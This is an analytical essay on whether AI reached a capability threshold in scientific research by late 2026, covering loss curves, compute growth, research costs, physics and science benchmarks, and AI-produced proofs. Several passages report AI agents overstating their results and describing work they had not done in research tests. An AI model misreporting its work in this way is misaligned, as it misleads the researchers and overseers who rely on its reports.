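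In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described something similar at a much larger scale in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's loss figures since 2022, measured on its internal code, along with the abilities that appeared as the loss fell. The figure for the newest model comes from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token, e^(−loss), assuming natural logarithms.

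| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | Not stated |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the solutions came one after another once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

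This is the best evidence that a smooth trend in prediction can produce a sudden change in science. But it is one company's account, and Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. The post also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly due to how it was measured.

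Loss also doesn't capture much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using Anthropic's own figures to compare models' losses with an index that combines scores on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. A forecaster who tracked only loss in 2024 would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models. o1 and o3 scored higher largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for correct answers.

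### Chips and methods

Spending on chips and improvements in method both raise capability, and they can be estimated separately. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations.

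*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic progress each year let developers match the previous year's models with about a sixth of the compute.

Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in effective compute, the amount that developers would have needed to get the same capability with the old methods. Effective compute grows 2.5 × 6 = 15 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits the curves above, that is about 1.2 powers of ten, with 0.4 from chips and 0.8 from methods. Spending accounts for somewhat less than a third of this growth, since part of the 2.5 comes from better chips rather than bigger budgets.

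| Growth in effective compute | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only, 2.5 times a year | 2.5 | 16 | 98 |
| Methods only, 6 times a year | 6 | 216 | 7,800 |
| Both, 15 times a year | 15 | 3,400 | 760,000 |

According to a 2025 podcast by Epoch AI, GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which could barely write coherent paragraphs. Methods also improved between the two models, so the full step was larger. Even so, the third row implies a change of broadly that size within five years.

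The effect of this growth on scientific problems depends on a rule that nobody has tested on research. If the odds of success rose fourfold for each tenfold increase in effective compute, as they did with inference compute in o1's contest scores, a type of problem that AI solves 1% of the time today would reach about 5% in a year, 21% in two, 57% in three and 87% in four. Steady growth in the inputs would then produce a capability threshold, with problems of that type seeming out of reach for most of 2027 and fairly routine by the end of 2030.

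Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capability over the past few years, and the record of individual models supports him. Training compute for the leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, according to Epoch AI, and xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. Yet Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 had already used less compute in its first stage of training than the model before it.

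Anthropic has a motive for stressing this point, but that is only a weak reason to doubt the figures. It wants lawmakers to stop relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models to regulate, and has called for 10^25 instead. A company that wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold.

### Why the two rates may not multiply

The figure of 15 times a year assumes that methods would improve at the same pace regardless of the supply of chips. That is probably wrong, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on computers. Kaplan himself says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

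Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's accounts, that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paid use. The other 73%, about $6.5 billion, included training, research and free users. A model can therefore be cheap to train and still depend on billions of dollars' worth of experiments.

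METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that figure very uncertain. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

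Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. He uses a formula in which

pace of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Part of the speed-up then comes from the extra compute, and AI's share falls below half. Tadepalli and METR can both be right about compute, because he is writing about experiments and METR's firm conclusion is about training runs. By his formula, halving the compute for research would slow progress in methods by about 27%, so a fall in spending would slow that progress as well as reduce the compute for training runs.

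A third explanation is that Anthropic got a one-off benefit from reasoning models, a year after OpenAI did. This would require neither AI researchers nor more experiments. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to explain it. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's pace won't keep doubling, and the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency may include one large improvement that can't be repeated.

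Efficiency gains also seem to depend on the size of the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and they left out reinforcement learning, so this doesn't refute the sixfold estimate. But if efficiency grew 1.9 times a year for models of every size, effective compute would grow about 4.8 times a year. It would reach 110 times today's level in three years and 2,400 times in five. The problem that starts at 1% would then reach even odds in late 2031 instead of late 2029.

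One reason for the gap may be that many improvements work best in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that might be 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Some apparent progress in methods would then exist only because developers had also bought more chips, and multiplying the rate of progress in methods by the rate of growth in computing power would count the chips twice. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

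### Whether the spending can continue

Growth in chips is the part of the calculation that depends most on investors. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, buyers would have to spend 1.8 times as much each year to keep computing power growing 2.5 times a year. After five years, they would be spending 18 times as much as today.

That looks unlikely, because the biggest buyers are already near the limit of what they can fund from income. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies have been borrowing to fill the gap. Világgazdaság puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at over $500 billion, of which the largest cloud companies account for $279 billion, more than two and a half times their total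 for 2025. Over three months, the extra interest that lenders demand for risk rose by 5.6 percentage points for the data-centre company CoreWeave and by 1.8 points for Oracle. OpenAI may burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast.

Growth in compute may also slow for reasons that have little to do with lenders. In the 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's researchers expected growth in the compute for a single training run to slow from five times a year to between 2.5 and three times. Part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, but beyond about six months it is better to wait for faster chips and better methods. Companies may also slow down on purpose. Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can monitor their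 models better.

None of this would stop progress. Chips already bought would keep working, and even flat sales would add to the total every quarter. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so developers will have larger machines next year almost whatever happens to lending now. A financial crisis in 2027 would probably delay the advances forecast for 2031 and after more than those forecast for 2028.

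### What a result costs

Three published prices from autumn 2026 show that harder theoretical work costs more. GPT-6 Astra's correct answers to Raju's physics problems, each about a day's work for an expert, cost under $3. *It Got to My Field*, a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, gives the other two prices: about $1,000 for a significant next step in a research programme in theoretical physics, and $15 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

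The $1,000 result began as a public challenge from the blogger, who had named several calculations that seemed to need enormous computing power. Staff at Anthropic did one of them with a model that anyone can use. (Anthropic then paid the blogger for a guest article about it, but did not control the conclusions.) The calculation was easier than it looked because a known method was enough. Over 90% of the computing cost went on running the language model, so the physics calculation itself cost less than $100. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

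OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and had a solution in 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). If every agent worked the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century, at about $17 an hour.

At any one time, harder results cost much more. The paper cost over 300 times as much as a test answer, and the famous problem cost 15,000 times as much as the paper. This fits the idea of gradual progress that people pay for, but these costs all come from a single season. Progress over time looks less steady. OpenAI had tried its models on open problems for over a year before the results came in quick succession, and the 4gravitons author doubts that anyone could have done the $1,000 calculation in the same way six months earlier.

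A simple formula shows why a result can go from impossible to cheap so quickly. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and somebody can recognise a correct answer, then on average

cost per result = *c* / *p*

Take a proof that needs 500 correct steps, with no chance to fix mistakes on the way, and let each attempt cost $1,000.

| Reliability per step | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average cost of a proof |
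|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 140 billion | $140 trillion |
| 99% | 1 in 152 | $152,000 |
| 99.9% | 61% | $1,650 |

At 95%, the proof would cost more than the world economy produces in a year. At 99%, a wealthy university could afford it, and at 99.9% a student could. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, which makes the change less extreme, but extra spending still matters most in the short period when a model is almost good enough. Before then it is a poor substitute for a better model, and afterwards it is hardly necessary.

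That period can be very short, since prices fall quickly once a result is possible. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, a $15 million proof would cost $1.7 million after one year and about $21,000 after three, while at the fastest it would cost about $17,000 after one year. These rates come from standard tests, and nobody knows whether they apply to research.

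The published prices are also too low in some respects. Companies tend to announce the problems they solve, so the prices leave out the money spent on failures. They also leave out the cost of developing the model and the earlier human work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians were already getting close to a solution to Navier–Stokes and generally expected it to be the next Millennium Problem solved. OpenAI paid $15 million for the last part of the work, and the same sum might have achieved nothing on a problem where people had made less progress.

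### What more compute cannot provide

Mathematicians who read the Navier–Stokes proof believed it was correct but said it had taught them very little. The manuscript runs to 166 pages and, as Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, "is not written for humans". This lack of understanding also matters for physics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would give researchers new tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft, and knowing only the answer doesn't provide those tools. The problem may be temporary, because explaining a proof is also a reasoning task, and a better model might rewrite this one clearly for a few dollars.

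From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025, according to Understanding AI. The largest yearly rise in the previous two decades was 8%. The jump is a clear break from the trend, but it is far smaller than a fifteenfold increase in effective compute. Nobody has time to read all the papers, and more compute doesn't change that. Paper counts are a crude measure of progress, though they suggest that the output of a whole field grows far more slowly than the compute behind it.

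Calculation alone can't answer some questions. The blog 4gravitons argues that quantum gravity mainly requires deciding which uncomfortable assumptions to accept, so greater technical skill won't settle it. That may be too pessimistic, because a calculation could still show that one of the options contradicts itself. But if several consistent theories remain, more compute can't replace the measurement needed to choose between them.

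## Controlled tests of scientific ability

Companies choose which open problems to attempt and which successes to announce, so a famous proof is poor evidence of how often AI would succeed on an ordinary research problem. Tests with known answers give an actual success rate. They could also help reveal a capability threshold, because researchers can give successive models the same questions. But a score can rise suddenly for reasons that have little to do with ability, and this has happened at least twice in physics in 2026.

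### Fifty unpublished physics problems

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the full test that Raju's 50 problems come from. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. The problems cover 11 areas, from fluid flow to black holes. They call these "turn-the-crank" problems because a physicist can solve them by applying known techniques to a new case.

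For example, Raju had co-written a paper about black strings, stretched-out relatives of black holes, in a space-time with five dimensions. The test problem is to find a similar result in four dimensions, and it is described in two dense sentences that don't mention the paper. A solver has to find the method, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. This took Raju about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that only a few other experts could have done it before AI agents, and that they would have needed several days.

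Each model got one prompt per problem, no human help, and usually an eight-hour limit. The researchers ran every model once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

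Most models did almost as well without web search, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No model solved that problem.

This is strong evidence that AI has crossed a capability threshold for well-defined calculations with known methods. However, the contributors held back any problems they hoped to publish soon, so the test contains nothing important by design. Some of them also used AI to work out their answers, so a few problems may have leaked to the companies. Because each model had only one run, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate is 89% to almost 100%, and its lead over Opus could be luck.

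The result seemed to arrive very quickly. In preliminary results that Raju presented in September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of the problems. When the full set was ready, Astra solved nearly 90%, according to Understanding AI. The researchers then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response listed apparent mistakes in several of the human answers. The contributors checked and agreed, which raised its score to 49 out of 50, or 98%.

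The scores of 60% and 98%, a month or two apart, aren't comparable because both the question set and the answer key changed, so the rise doesn't establish a threshold. Correcting the key would probably have raised the September score too.

### Why a score can jump when ability doesn't

Suppose that the researchers had kept the same questions and answers throughout. A standard way to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of a test is

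chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has even odds of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If all the questions are equally hard, raising the score from 60% to 98% takes 3.5 more units of ability, because the odds must rise from 1.5:1 to 49:1.

If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the same gain in ability has a much smaller effect. When difficulty has a standard deviation of 5 units, the score rises only from 60% to about 82%, because the model could already answer many questions and many others are still far too hard for it. So the size of a jump depends partly on how the questions were chosen. Raju's team asked for problems that take an expert about a day, and a model that can solve one of those can probably solve many. The open problems of a whole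 science differ far more in difficulty, so the same improvement would produce a more gradual rise.

By this formula, going from 60% to 90% takes 1.8 units and going from 90% to 98% takes another 1.7, so nearly half of the apparent gain in ability came from correcting the physicists' mistakes in the answer key. Single questions also have a large effect near the top of the scale, where one more wrong answer would have lowered Astra's estimated ability by 0.7 units. Fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, combined with o1's contest scores, would imply that the odds of success rise about fivefold a year. At that rate, 0.7 units would be about five months of progress, and the whole 3.5 units would take about two years.

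Grading made an even bigger difference to CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics challenges that Epoch AI describes as modelled on entry-level research projects. The Decoder reported a score of 9.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in late 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 32% by mid-2026. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere then went through 56 of the challenges, worked out their own answers, repaired unclear questions and dropped two. Sol scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. It scored 83% even before the repairs, so most of the increase came from better grading, which raised the score by more than twice as much as about eight months of new models had.

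The Yale team's correction to another test is less convincing. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions, the team reviewed only the questions that Sol had missed on every attempt and removed the faulty ones. This could hardly lower Sol's score, and shrinking the set from 202 questions to 116 is enough to explain the whole rise from 47% to 79%. The team was right to remove faulty questions, but a fair correction would also look for them among the questions Sol got right.

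A measure that combines many tests is less affected by a faulty answer key or a narrow set of questions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a formula like the one above to put models on a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points and Sol 162. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, they have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At either rate, the four-point gap between Sol and Astra equals about three months of progress. This suggests that AI's general ability didn't jump when Astra reached the top of Raju's test, although an average over many skills could hide a jump in physics alone.

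### Tests in chemistry, biology and materials

In December 2025, OpenAI published FrontierScience, a test covering physics, chemistry and biology. It has an olympiad track of 100 short-answer questions written by medallists from international science contests, and a research track of 60 tasks written by scientists with doctorates. An AI grader marks each research answer out of ten, and seven points count as a pass. At launch, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track.

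OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so those scores are now most useful for showing the gap between the tracks. The same model scored three times as high on questions with short, definite answers. The pass mark could also create an artificial threshold. A model that improved from six points to seven on every research task would go from 0% to 100%.

Adrian Mirza and colleagues tested models on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, and reported in 2025 that the best models beat the best human chemists in the study on average. The models still failed some basic tasks and were overconfident in their wrong answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, published the same year, covered practical problems in laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 got 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

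*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, against 7% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models were more than a year older than Astra. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score on written questions about laboratory work as evidence that the work itself will go faster.

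Some newer tests require AI to design experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one in which an AI agent must measure how an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent gets the result of one heating experiment and can design and run up to four more. It also gets a computer simulator that may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a glued joint in the sample. When the simulator left out real physical effects, only Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

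Noticing that a trusted model is wrong is an important scientific skill, especially in materials design. But the sample in this test is simulated, so the agent never has to attach a sensor or work out why a heater has stopped.

Data from real experiments have been harder for AI. *AI Is Bad at Physics*, by fessus, discusses a Peking University test in which agents tried to reproduce experimental physics papers. The agents could explain the methods, but none reproduced a paper's full numerical results, because they kept making small errors in data analysis and simulation. The models came out before May 2026, so the result is probably out of date. A score of zero is also a poor guide to how far away success is, because one small error can spoil a long analysis.

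### Research without an answer key

All these tests start with a question someone else has chosen. Chandra and colleagues, like Harlow, point out that a checkable calculation comes late in a project, after a physicist has built a theory and chosen what to ask about it. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are bad at making this switch and dwell on details that people find dull.

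Testers have begun to add some of these stages. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results in theoretical physics, and 43 that change the conditions so that the published derivation no longer applies. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. These were chosen because proposed solutions would be fairly easy to check, so the test still leaves out questions like what holds the electron pairs together in cuprates.

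Most tests of complete research projects come from AI research, where agents can run the experiments on computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human method they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain that the human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

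The comparison was demanding because it measured each model against a published method, which was one success among many research groups' attempts to improve training. It also involved only one method, so another choice might have given quite different percentages. The test can't easily track progress, because the two newer models that came closer to matching the method had already been exposed to it.

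Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, let the agents choose their own approach to a broader question. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 to cover running the model, and further money for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed Claude's papers as if for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection.

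The agents did all of the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven people who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own AI reviewers rejected every draft, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

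One of the two human reviewers wrote that the agent had made "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion. In most sciences that mistake would delay research. For example, a laboratory that wrongly abandons a promising drug target may not return to it for years.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. It might still soon be out of date, because poor use of a budget and giving up too early look like faults that further training could fix, and Astra came out after these runs.

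According to Inc. Russia, a test at Carnegie Mellon University did include Astra, along with eight other AI systems. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Each system attempted all 15, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the scientists' requirements, including those by Astra, which had answered 49 of Raju's 50 problems.

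In the same test, 114 papers failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because the system described work that it hadn't done. Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine systems failed it every time. But Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its judgments of quality only about two-thirds of the time. The difference between the systems is therefore less certain than the overall failure.

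Working in large groups doesn't seem to give agents better ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 studies, mostly about AI, that AI agents carried out over 12 weeks. People chose the broad themes and the agents chose the hypotheses. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or setting, compared with 89% of recent human papers. But according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges scored the human papers only slightly higher for novelty, at 7.45 out of 10 against 7.05. The judges scored the agents' papers much higher for rigour. If AI judges give less original papers nearly the same novelty scores, developers will find it hard to use those judges to train models to produce new ideas.

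Agents do far better when a single number defines success. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports an Anthropic experiment in which a weak AI model had to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers got to 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the winning method on one of its commercial models, it found no significant improvement. The agents' method suited the particular small models in the experiment. A materials scientist would run the same risk with an AI that optimised a simulated property, and would have to make the material to find out whether the result held.

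The best evidence about how fast AI is improving at real research work comes from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. At that pace, the odds of success would grow roughly six- to ninefold in a year. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks people chose to give the agents.

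If the odds kept growing at those rates, agents would succeed at 90% of both kinds of task by early 2028. It would take longer if the remaining tasks are much harder than those agents already complete. The staff would also still be choosing the tasks. Finished work must also meet a higher standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

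## Mathematics and theoretical physics: the closest case to a threshold

Mathematics and theoretical physics are the parts of science most likely to have crossed a threshold. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, including one from 1859, and proved a theorem about the forces inside atoms. By contrast, none of the AI systems in the Carnegie Mellon test wrote an acceptable paper on an open scientific problem.

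### From old papers to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025, the best-known claim of this kind was a mistake. Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers.

GPT-5 produced a small but real result two months later. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that it had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. The model used techniques from a different part of the subject than usual.

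In February 2026 an AI model contributed to particle physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and theorists describe their collisions with amplitudes, numbers that give the probability of each outcome. Physicists had long assumed one class of these amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how physicists found an exception when the gluons' directions line up in a particular way. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions grew faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

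The physicists chose the problem, knew where to look and checked the result. One of them, Andrew Strominger, had been unimpressed by earlier versions of ChatGPT, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

Results came faster in the summer. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had solved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. An OpenAI model also settled a favourite problem of the computer scientist Henry Yuen, about players who share quantum entanglement and must win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning falls at least as fast as a power of the number of copies, and the model proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen recalls in *On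 OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 had made little progress on the problem a month earlier.

On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, spins faster and faster in a shrinking region until its velocity becomes infinite. OpenAI says the energy stays finite throughout, as physics requires.

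Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The solved problems included a 1940s problem in operator algebra, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

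On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion and misses by only 38,262, as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number *x* above 2,657 is less than

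√*x* × ln(*x*) / (8π)

For a trillion, that is about 1.1 million. The October release had included a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, which allows errors of very roughly *x*^(7/8). For a trillion, that is about 32 billion, nearly as many as there are primes below a trillion.

### What the Yang–Mills proof establishes

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe every known force except gravity. Light beams pass through each other because photons carry no electric charge. Gluons carry the kind of charge they respond to, so they act on one another, which makes the equations much harder to solve.

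Physicists often deal with this by replacing space and time with a grid of points, calculating on the grid, and making it finer. To prove that the theory exists, a mathematician has to show that the results approach a definite theory as the spacing shrinks to zero and the grid grows to fill all of space and time. The mathematician also has to show that this theory obeys a set of precise axioms. Few people tried because, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, most physicists didn't know enough mathematics, most mathematicians didn't know enough physics, and the problem looked too difficult to build a career on.

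OpenAI's model wrote a 1,147-page manuscript covering the "pure" theory, which has gluons but no quarks, and two more elaborate theories. The model also produced a proof for the pure theory of about a million lines in Lean, a proof-checking program. Five outside physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof for the pure theory. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to understand the written proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

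The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit thinks OpenAI oversold the theorem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit (2026) argues that OpenAI's proof is a "compactness" argument. Such an argument shows that some selection of ever finer grids leads to a limit, but not that other selections lead to the same one. Similarly, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never settles, but taking every second term gives either all 1s or all −1s, depending on the starting point. The rules of the Millennium Prize exclude such proofs unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as that it satisfies the axioms.

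Arthur Jaffe, who wrote those rules with Edward Witten, was one of the five physicists. Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". This counts against Woit's charge that OpenAI's claim was "extremely misleading". But Woit is right that the proof leaves a lot open. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the accompanying paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove the limit is unique when the grid becomes infinitely large.

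The other half of the prize problem is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Creating anything out of empty space would then take a minimum energy, Δ. A mass gap is surprising because the gluons in the equations have no mass. Simulations suggest that gluons appear only in clumps, the lightest of which is nearly twice as heavy as a proton.

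A gap is easy to obtain in a finite box, because waves in a box of length *L* have a lowest possible energy proportional to 1/*L*, just as a guitar string has a lowest note. That energy falls to zero as the box grows, so a proof has to show that Δ does not fall to zero with it. Witten thinks such a proof is "pretty far off", because AI has no earlier work on the mass gap to build on, whereas it did for existence.

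Solving either half of the problem would tell us nothing new about nature. Physicists already use Yang–Mills theory to make very accurate predictions, and a proof that the theory exists mathematically wouldn't change them. A proof of the mass gap would be more useful, since it might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. But it would still be a proof about equations, and it would hold even if nature followed different ones.

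OpenAI also announced proofs for theories that include quarks and for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that this completion has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. In late November the physicists' group released this material without endorsing it.

### A threshold or a year of steps

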